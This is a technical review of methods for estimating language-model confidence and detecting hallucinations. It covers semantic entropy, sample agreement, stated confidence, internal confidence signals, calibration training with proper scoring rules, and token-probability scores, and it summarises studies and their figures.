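Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 8,000 TriviaQA questions with OPT, an open model that had only been pretrained. The largest version, with 30 billion parameters, answered 50.6% of the questions correctly. Its ten samples per question had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when its answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the distinct meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy gave 0.83. They labeled answers as right or wrong using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, but report that other word-matching rules gave similar results.

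Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test with six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used five question sets, including TriviaQA, NQ-Open and a set of biomedical questions, and gave the models no supporting passages. One set consisted of arithmetic word problems, so not all of the evidence concerns factual recall. For each question, they graded one answer generated at temperature 0.1 and computed the entropy from ten more generated at temperature 1.

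Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe. The version of semantic entropy that uses only answer counts did about as well as the probability-weighted one, so it is an option for anyone without access to token probabilities. All six models date from 2023, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

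Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They write that the method "does not guarantee factuality", because it does not detect errors that a model makes systematically, for instance when its training data repeated a common misconception.

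The AUROC of 0.790 is calculated over all wrong answers, including systematic ones, so Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. But 0.790 is the right figure for a user who wants to catch all errors.

### How many samples to take

With two samples, the count-only score has just two possible values, because the answers either agree or don't. Five samples have seven possible combinations of group sizes and ten samples have 42, so the score can make finer distinctions.

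More samples also make it less likely that a guess repeats by chance. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, two samples will both contain that error 36% of the time, five samples will all contain it 8% of the time, and ten samples 0.6% of the time. If the model gives the wrong answer 90% of the time, ten samples will still all contain it 35% of the time. Extra samples help much less against errors like this, and not at all against an error the model makes every time.

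The gains from drawing more samples shrink fairly quickly. Manakul and colleagues scored whole passages by asking a language model about the samples, then compared the scores with human ratings. The correlation was 0.783 with 20 samples and 0.765 with only four. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that fewer than 20 samples are often enough. In later studies, Li and colleagues took five samples per question, and Bouchard and Chauhan took 15 but noted that fewer would do in practice.

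Agreement also becomes more informative with more samples in models that reason before answering. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on mathematics tasks, the AUROC of sample agreement rose from 0.706 to 0.761 and then 0.794 as the number of samples increased, averaged over models and tasks. The size of the gain may differ for questions of factual recall. Each extra sample also takes more compute with these models because it includes a new chain of reasoning.

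A better estimate of semantic entropy can reduce the number of samples needed. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to combine the samples with prior expectations. Its method performed as well as other estimates with 41% fewer samples on average.

### What temperature to use

Temperature changes the score even when the model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose Vienna, Salzburg and Graz are single tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. The true entropy is 0.90 nats at that temperature, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.04 at 2. A threshold chosen at one temperature will therefore flag too many or too few answers at another.

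If the temperature is too low, the samples agree whether or not the model knows the answer. If it is too high, even known answers start to vary. Kuhn and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best for OPT on TriviaQA. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) got a different result on the same question set with GPT-3.5-Turbo:

| Temperature | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.579 |
| 0.7 | 0.679 |
| 1.0 | 0.700 |
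| 1.4 | 0.732 |

The margins of error are around 0.05, so only the result at 0.3 is clearly different from the others. The studies' results may differ because they used different models. Training a model for conversation tends to concentrate its probability on fewer answers, so GPT-3.5-Turbo may need a higher temperature than OPT to produce equally varied answers. *HACK* (2025) also found a drawback to low temperatures. With Mistral models, more hallucinations had low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

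No single temperature seems to be best for every model. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* tuned the temperature and got better detection than with the usual fixed values of 0.5 and 1. But tuning only works with models that let the user set the temperature.

### Judging equivalence, and what it costs

Semantic entropy also depends on the model that groups answers by meaning. In the composer example, wrongly putting one of the six Vienna answers in its own group raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.17. Wrongly merging the Vienna and Salzburg answers instead lowers it to 0.33, which hides most of the disagreement.

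Kuhn and colleagues used a natural language inference model with 1.5 billion parameters. They checked it against 300 hand-labelled generations and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 instead because its judgements agreed well with people's.

Even a careful comparison of sampled answers can use the wrong standard for agreement. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model correctly answered "1 October 1998". Some of its samples gave the full date and others only the year. Because the year does not entail the date, the software put them in separate groups and flagged the correct answer. Whether the two should count as the same depends on how precise an answer the user wants.

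Generating the samples usually takes most of the compute. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure requires eleven generations per question instead of one. Comparing the answers takes less compute if the judge is a small model. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but comparing each new answer with only one member of each group reduces this to between 12 and 22 in the composer example, depending on the order of the answers. Each pair may need two checks, one in each direction, so the comparisons can also take substantial compute if the judge is a large commercial model.

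Li and colleagues found that methods using repeated generation consistently required more computation than those that reuse a single answer, and that the extra computation helped less on question answering than on reasoning and code. Bouchard and Chauhan advise against scores based on natural language inference when a system has to respond quickly. Researchers have trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from a single generation.

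Once a system has sampled several answers, other signals may add little. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) took ten samples per prompt from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 models and trained classifiers on graded examples to combine several confidence scores. A classifier that used only scores based on the text of the samples did nearly as well as one that also used token probabilities and the model's assessments of its own answers.

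### Questions with several right answers

Sample agreement works poorly when a question has more than one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions about headache drugs. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, the model answers acetaminophen in 18 of 20 samples, so the agreement is 0.9. When asked for any over-the-counter headache drug, it is again right in 18 of 20 samples, but it answers ibuprofen in 12 and acetaminophen in 6, so the agreement with acetaminophen is only 0.3.

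Semantic entropy has the same problem. If the two wrong samples mean the same thing, the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90. The composer example has the same entropy, even though at most 60% of its samples could be right, compared with the 90% that are right here.

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built MACE (Multi-Answer Confidence Estimation), a set of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers each. The questions cover awards, political offices, regions, rivers, languages and numbers. Many use templates such as "Name one person who received this award between these years", where widening the range of years adds right answers without changing the rest of the wording. Wang and colleagues tested 15 methods on models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families. The sampling methods used 20 samples at a temperature of 1, and GPT-4o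 judged which answers were equivalent.

The table shows average accuracy and confidence for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent. Wang and colleagues convert an entropy H to a confidence score with the formula e^(−H), which would turn 0.90 nats into 41%.

| | 1 right answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Sample agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Semantic entropy, as confidence | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
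| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Average agreement was close to accuracy on questions with one right answer, but 26 points too low on questions with six. Stated confidence fell much less as the number of right answers increased, but it was far too high throughout.

The problem was worse for larger models. Agreement was 15.4 points lower on questions with six right answers than on questions with one for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and 5.6 points lower for the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models know more of the right answers and so alternate among more of them. If so, disagreement on these questions can be a sign that the model knows several right answers.

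Semantic confidence aggregation adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of looking for one dominant answer. Two right answers with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 total 0.9, while twenty scattered guesses with probabilities of 0.01 each total only 0.2. The first version of the method groups answers by meaning and drops groups with low totals, but skipping both steps worked about equally well. The total is useful for ranking answers, but it is not a probability because it can exceed 1.

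The next table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-70B as questions with more correct answers are added. The count-only version adds up the shares of all groups above a threshold.

| Method | 1 only | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 4 | 1, 2, 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.781 | 0.753 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.758 | 0.725 |
| Aggregation, no threshold | 0.805 | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.767 |
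| Aggregation, count-only | 0.771 | 0.772 | 0.752 | 0.730 |

Aggregation did best on every mix, but the improvement is modest. Its AUROC still fell by 0.038 from the first column to the last, compared with 0.049 for plain agreement. The loss should be smaller in ordinary use, because three quarters of the questions in the full mix have several right answers, probably far more than in most factual question sets.

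The fix also requires token probabilities. The version that uses only counts does worse than plain agreement, and it is useless without a threshold because the groups' shares always add up to 1. Someone who can see only the model's text can sometimes avoid the problem by narrowing the question, for example by asking for the first person to receive an award after a given year.

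## Asking the model how sure it is

Asking a model how sure it is adds only a few tokens to a single reply, so it is much cheaper than repeated sampling. A simple prompt is:

> Answer the question in a few words. Then give the probability that your answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100.

If the reply is "Vienna, 85", the verbalised confidence is 0.85.

### Ways of asking

The prompt can define the confidence scale. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used four-option multiple-choice questions, with a prompt that defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess.

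The model can also express its confidence as a label. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). The midpoint of each range can serve as the score. A hedge such as "I think it was Vienna" is harder to use because a person or another model has to turn it into a number.

Confidence formats with fewer values produce more ties between answers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to state its confidence in several formats. Over eight question sets outside the training subject, mean AUROC was 0.642 with the labels low, medium and high, 0.670 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.687 with probabilities to two decimal places.

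The model can give its confidence along with the answer or in a second turn. The ten-label prompt uses a second turn that shows the model the question and its earlier answer and requests a label without an explanation. This requires another call, but the request for a rating can't affect the answer. In P(True), the model also judges an existing answer, but the score comes from a token probability.

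Another choice is whether to ask for one guess or several. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) describes an inconsistency that earlier researchers found, in which a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and then, when sampled again, a different answer with 95%. A prompt that asks for three guesses and a probability for each makes the model rate the alternatives together, although the probabilities may still add up to more than 100%.

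Small changes in wording can matter too. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale and whether the prompt asked for a "probability", "confidence" or "certainty", and found that stated confidence was not robust to these changes, though larger models were steadier. Some replies contain no usable number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its replies to a paraphrased prompt on one dataset. Dropping unusable replies can make a model that refuses hard questions look better than it is, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues count each one as a random answer with 25% confidence.

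### How well models do

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) showed that a language model could learn to state calibrated confidence in words. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But simple prompts still produced overconfident numbers, as Cacioli (2026) notes in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared many ways of asking for confidence and found that models were still overconfident, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

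Small open models can be very overconfident on hard questions. The models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* correctly answered 16 to 29% of the ten-option exam questions in MMLU-Pro, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On easier question sets, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probabilities.

ConfidenceBench, built by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, tests larger commercial models. Its 200 private questions are about spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Only the questions about books resemble an ordinary test of factual recall. Fifteen models answered every question three times.

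The main measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer stated with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score from guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

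The Brier score also depends on accuracy, which makes that baseline a little misleading. A model that is right with frequency a, and always gives a as its confidence, has a Brier score of a(1 − a) even though its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The last column of the table gives this value for each model.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it always stated its accuracy |
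|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models have practically the same Brier score, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview because it answered more questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 because its confidence was more informative. Flash-Lite nearly always stated a confidence of either around 25% or between 80 and 100%, and it would have scored much better by stating the same number for every question. The human tester, who had internet access and one minute per question, beat a fixed number by the largest margin.

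Models can also be underconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 stated less confidence than its accuracy justified in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, high-performing models tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that. All the models in the table have newer successors, so these scores mainly show how widely models can differ.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), an audit from September, found a different pattern in a more recent model. Sánchez gave models synthetic financial documents and tools for searching them, then asked 41 questions three times each. When the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers confidence scores between 90 and 100. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were marked right. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence a little more,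 with 97 answers between 90 and 100, of which 94.8% were right, and 20 between 80 and 89, of which 65% were right.

The questions came with evidence, so errors could come from misreading or wrongly combining documents, and the results may not carry over to factual recall. The grader also rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so GPT-5.6 Sol was probably less overconfident than measured. Recalibration could lower all of its confidence scores, but it would not help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

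### Whether reasoning first helps

Podolak and Verma tested whether a model gives better confidence scores if it reasons before answering. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason. They shortened its reasoning by cutting it off, and lengthened it by adding the word "Wait" and letting the model continue.

The table shows the results for 126 fact-retrieval questions. For semantic entropy, the model gave ten answers without reasoning, and the most common answer counted as its prediction.

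| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence, brief reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |

Reasoning barely changed the accuracy, so most of the gain came from better confidence scores. Semantic entropy still had the highest AUROC and used fewer tokens, but the margins of error (0.04 for stated confidence and 0.03 for semantic entropy) are large enough that the two may be equally good. The result also comes from one model and a small set of questions.

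The overconfidence remained despite the better ranking. Across all 270 questions, including mathematics, stated confidence after longer reasoning still averaged about 80% for wrong answers and about 95% for right ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-8B, which also reasons before it answers. On PopQA, it answered 21% of questions correctly and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.749, but the ECE was 0.641.

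More reasoning also seems to have diminishing returns. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The difference between the last two is smaller than the variation between runs.

Podolak and Verma suggest that reasoning helps because it brings up alternative answers, much as repeated sampling does. A separate model given only the reasoning could reconstruct similar confidence scores. They also argue that the model has no hidden confidence signal to report, so it has to generate alternatives before it can judge its uncertainty. Experiments on the internals of other models suggest that this claim is too strong.

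### What the number reflects inside the model

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model computes the confidence it states. The model might do so only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might assess the answer automatically as it finishes writing it, then store the result and retrieve it later.

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B and TriviaQA. The prompt contained the question, the model's own answer, a line break, and a request, ending in a colon, for one of ten confidence labels. A model processes text in order, so at the line break it has not yet processed the request. If its hidden state at the line break already determines the confidence it later states, the assessment must have started before the request.

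The first experiment used steering, which means changing a model's hidden states during processing to see how its output changes. Kumaran and colleagues found a direction that distinguished answers with high stated confidence from those with low, and shifted the hidden state along it. Doing this at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 (layers are the successive stages of computation that each token passes through). Steering at the final colon also worked, but mostly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

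They then used activation patching, which restores part of a disrupted computation to see whether that part is enough to recover the output. For answers with high stated confidence, they replaced the answer tokens' internal representations with averages from other questions, which lowered the stated confidence to the lowest label. Restoring the original state at the line break brought back part of the confidence, and restoring it at the final colon brought back nearly all of it. The line break again had its effect in earlier layers than the colon. In a related test, replacing the state at either position with an average partly disrupted the stated confidence.

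Kumaran and colleagues also swapped the line break's hidden state between questions to test whether it stores only the answer. Moving the state from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the confidence the model stated, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers of similar confidence did not produce these shifts, so the state must include information about confidence that carries over from one question to another.

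Researchers traced how this information moves by blocking attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens, between chosen positions. Preventing the final colon from using the question and answer changed about 10% of the stated confidences, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, preventing the colon from using the line break changed about 21%. Preventing the line break from using the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers. This suggests information moves from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

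With the longer prompt, blocking the direct path from the line break to the colon had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information travelled through the many tokens in between. The effects elsewhere were only partial, so there may be other routes too. The main pattern also appeared with other question sets and in Qwen 2.5 7B. It was largely the same in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, although disrupting the line break alone had less effect there because the reasoning also carried information about confidence.

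The stored signal is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Even so, the stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the answer's average token log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Steering changes the stated confidence without changing the answer, so the experiments identify where the confidence comes from but don't establish whether it is justified.

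### Rewarding honest numbers

One way to improve a model's stated confidence is to train it with a reward that depends on both that confidence and whether the answer is correct. The reward should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability of being correct gives the highest expected reward. The rule is strictly proper if every other number gives a lower expected reward.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states c. The penalty is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

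p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on c, and the second is zero only when c equals p. If p is 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules reward a model for exaggerating its confidence. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, scored as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the expected penalty is 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.40 for stating 1.

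Training can reward correct answers at the same time. One method, RLCR, uses

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states c = p has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². This grows with p, so the model gains nothing by giving answers that it knows are wrong and stating zero confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) instead applies the Brier score to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible confidence token.

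A proper scoring rule gives a model the best expected score for reporting the confidence it actually has, but it can't supply information the model lacks. If nothing inside the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, the best it can do is report its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help detect errors because the score is always the same.

Training can also stall before the model's stated confidences reach their best values. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, so a confidence value that the model hardly ever generates has little chance to become more common. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled three models before this kind of training and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5.

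Wang, Luo and colleagues show this mathematically. Each possible confidence value has a parameter that controls how often the model states it, and the expected change in that parameter is proportional to

(probability of stating the value) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states either 0.95 or 0.3. If it states 0.3 only 1% of the time, training pushes it towards 0.3 about 25 times less strongly than if it stated each number half the time. Training Qwen3-8B with the RLCR reward on mathematics lowered the ECE on the training questions but did not raise the AUROC. The model mostly moved between a few numbers it used often.

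The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence levels. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. Every target value appears equally often in the training examples. The model learns confidence from all responses but learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.

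The table shows how Qwen3-8B then did on questions of factual recall, although all of the training used mathematics.

| Training | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | PopQA AUROC | PopQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 | 0.369 | 0.749 | 0.641 |
| RLCR | 0.817 | 0.233 | 0.769 | 0.479 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.815 | 0.107 | 0.766 | 0.322 |

CalibSFT made the confidence scores much better calibrated but did not improve the ranking on either set. On NQ-Open, it raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.705 to 0.722. RLCR therefore provided most of the benefit on these sets for someone who only wants to flag the least reliable answers. Even after both stages, the model was far too confident on PopQA's more obscure questions. The TriviaQA figures may also be less reliable because the grader, another copy of Qwen3-8B, could share the trained model's mistakes. PopQA's grader instead checked the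 text for an accepted answer.

### Learning from repeated samples

Developers can also sample several answers to each question during training and teach the model to state a confidence based on them. Users then benefit from the extra samples without drawing them. In *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), a model that answered a question correctly in 90% of its samples learned to say that it was about 90% confident. Another version used phrases such as "I'm absolutely certain".

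These targets are based on how many of the model's sampled answers are correct, so computing them requires an answer key. Agreement among the samples could be used without one, but it would give a high target to a wrong answer that the model repeats.

Cacioli tested this method on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, with a preregistered plan and success criteria. Before training, 97.7% of the model's stated confidences on TriviaQA were at or near the maximum, and their AUROC was 0.554. A probe on the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.805, so the hidden states contained much more information about its errors than the stated confidences did.

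For each of 2,000 training questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers and set a confidence target, from 5% if none were right to 95% if all were. As planned, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This version failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy falling from 57.2% to 49.6%.

The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. The model was always right on 963 of the 2,000 questions and always wrong on 729, so nearly all the remaining questions had high confidence targets. The model could fit these targets well by always stating 95%.

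Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 for a score based on the model's token probabilities. A control with the same targets assigned to random questions had an AUROC of 0.501, so learning the format alone did not explain the gain. Accuracy was 49.7%, practically the same as in the failed version, so the filter had not protected accuracy either.

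The trained model almost always gave its confidence as either 95% or 5%. It stated 95% for 498 test answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% for 494, of which 22.3% were right. These scores can flag answers that are likely to be wrong, but they are not accurate probabilities. The improvement carried over only partly to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. The result comes from one model and one training run, so it needs replication.

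Cacioli describes the method as compressing a ten-sample signal with an AUROC of 0.999 into a single reply. But that signal appears to be the number of correct samples, which no one can count without knowing the correct answers. The 0.999 is therefore not a fair estimate of how well sample agreement could work in practice, and comparing the trained model with it probably overstates how much the compression lost.

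Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, designed a target called CogConf that also considers how varied the wrong answers are. Let A be the share of right answers, U the share of abstentions and D the entropy of the error groups divided by the logarithm of the number of samples. The target is

- 0.25 × (1 − U) × (1 − D) if no sample is right
- A + 0.25 × (1 − A) × D if at least one sample is right

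In the first case, D covers only wrong answers. In the second, abstentions count as another group of errors.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to the same question. If six are right and the other four repeat the same error, the target is 0.6. If the four errors all differ, the target rises to 0.66, because no wrong answer is nearly as common as the right one. If all ten answers are wrong, the target is 0 when they all differ and 0.25 when they are all the same.

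The last case follows from CogConf's aim, which is to make the model state how strongly it believes something. This is a drawback for detecting hallucinations, because a wrong answer that the model always repeats gets a higher confidence target than a guess that varies across samples. Sample agreement already misses these repeated wrong answers.

Li, He and colleagues rewarded models for stating a confidence score close to the target and gave a bonus for a correct answer. The table shows averages over TriviaQA and the multiple-choice set CommonsenseQA.

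| Training target | Llama-3-8B AUROC | Llama-3-8B ECE | Mistral-7B AUROC | Mistral-7B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 0.265 | 0.610 | 0.273 |
| Share of right samples | 0.614 | 0.102 | 0.702 | 0.148 |
| CogConf | 0.642 | 0.075 | 0.727 | 0.078 |

CogConf did better than a simpler target, the share of sampled answers that were correct, but most of the gain in Mistral's AUROC came from the simpler target. Llama's AUROC stayed low with both targets. A competing method based on a logarithmic scoring rule had an AUROC of 0.621 for Llama and 0.627 for Mistral.

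### What a model learns from such training

A trained model might learn to recognise its errors, or it might learn a shortcut that usually works. To distinguish these possibilities, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026, *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*) trained ten open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the training and test questions came from different categories.

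Multiple-choice questions made it possible to calculate two quantities exactly. Accuracy was the probability that the original model gave to the right option. Concentration was one minus the ratio of the entropy over the options to its maximum possible value, so it was 1 if all the probability was on one option and 0 if it was spread evenly. The two can differ sharply. If a model puts 90% of its probability on a wrong option, 4% on the right one and 3% on each of the other two, its accuracy is 0.04 but its concentration is 0.69.

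Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but for a score that a probe read from the hidden states. Yax and colleagues trained the rest of the model to make this score more accurate. The two correlations therefore differ in both the training and the way confidence was measured.

The models learned different things from the training depending on the subject. On the medical questions, the trained score of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The score was too high on many questions for which the model firmly preferred a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the true accuracy was often lower. On arithmetic, the score correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with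 concentration (0.84).

Most of the models showed the same pattern. On the academic and medical questions, the correlation with concentration was higher than the correlation with accuracy by an average of 0.12. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27.

Yax and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic categories closely resembled one another, whereas a medical specialty in the test set might have little in common with those in training. To check this, they tested every trained model on every question set. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but tracked concentration on academic and medical ones. Models trained on the other subjects tracked concentration on every set, including arithmetic.

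The pattern also held for individual questions. The further a test question was from the training questions in meaning, the more the score tracked concentration rather than accuracy. The score began to track concentration early in training and accuracy later. When the probe read from the middle of the network instead of the end, the score still tracked concentration but tracked accuracy only weakly.

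Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general signal, how strongly they favour one option, and also learned how well they do on familiar kinds of question. They tested only fairly small models, which answered without reasoning, so larger models might learn more. This general signal is closely related to sample agreement, since a model that puts most of its probability on one option will choose that option in most samples. On unfamiliar subjects, training may therefore produce mainly a way to estimate sample agreement with less computation, which would miss many of the confident errors that sample agreement misses.

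## Reading token probabilities and hidden states

Scores based on token probabilities or hidden states can be computed from a single answer, so they take far less compute than repeated sampling. However, commercial services often don't give users access to either the probabilities or the hidden states.

### The probability of an answer

The most direct score is the sequence probability, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ for an answer of n tokens. The length-normalised form takes the geometric mean of the same numbers:

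length-normalised probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, so a low perplexity means high confidence:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Suppose an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98. Its sequence probability is 0.335, its length-normalised probability is 0.76 and its perplexity is 1.31. A simpler alternative is the lowest token probability, here 0.4.

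Answer length distorts the first two scores in opposite directions. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a sequence probability of 0.60, while two tokens with 0.8 each have 0.64, even though every token in the longer answer is more probable. Normalising fixes this case but inflates the score in the four-token example, where only the first token was uncertain. If the same name were a single token with a probability of 0.4, its normalised score would be 0.4 instead of 0.76.

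*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) reports that average confidence tends to rise with the length of the name in the answer. In one example, the prompt asks about Obama and the answer is about Harry Potter. The token probabilities are close to zero up to "Harry Potter", then close to the maximum from "philosopher" onwards, because the name makes the rest of the title predictable.

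Sequence probability can also understate a model's confidence when an answer can be worded in several ways. A model asked for the capital of France might give "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.15. The total probability for Paris is 0.95, but the sequence probability of the first wording is 0.5. An answer with just one natural wording and a probability of 0.6 would score higher despite its lower total probability. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning, but it needs several samples.

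When probability is spread over several correct wordings, a wrong answer can be the most probable one. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, point out that there may be many ways to complete a sentence correctly and few ways to complete it wrongly. If three correct wordings have probabilities of 0.2 each and one wrong wording has 0.4, the wrong one is the most probable. They add that a sentence's probability depends heavily on how common its words are, so a true statement about an obscure name can be less probable than a false one in everyday words. Asking for the shortest possible answer should reduce the problems of length and wording, but not the effect of word frequency.

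### Confidence at the first token

If later tokens mostly follow from the first, the first may carry most of the useful information. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) found that the first token of a hallucinated passage was far easier to detect than the later ones, though it studied answers based on supplied documents. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) tested the idea on closed-book questions.

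Their method generates one answer, taking the most probable token at each step. It skips spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. It then takes the 100 most probable candidates at that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes their entropy H. The score is

first-token confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

The score is 1 if all the probability is on one token and 0 if it is spread evenly over all 100 tokens. An even split between two tokens still gives 0.85, so the score is useful for ranking answers but is not the probability that an answer is right.

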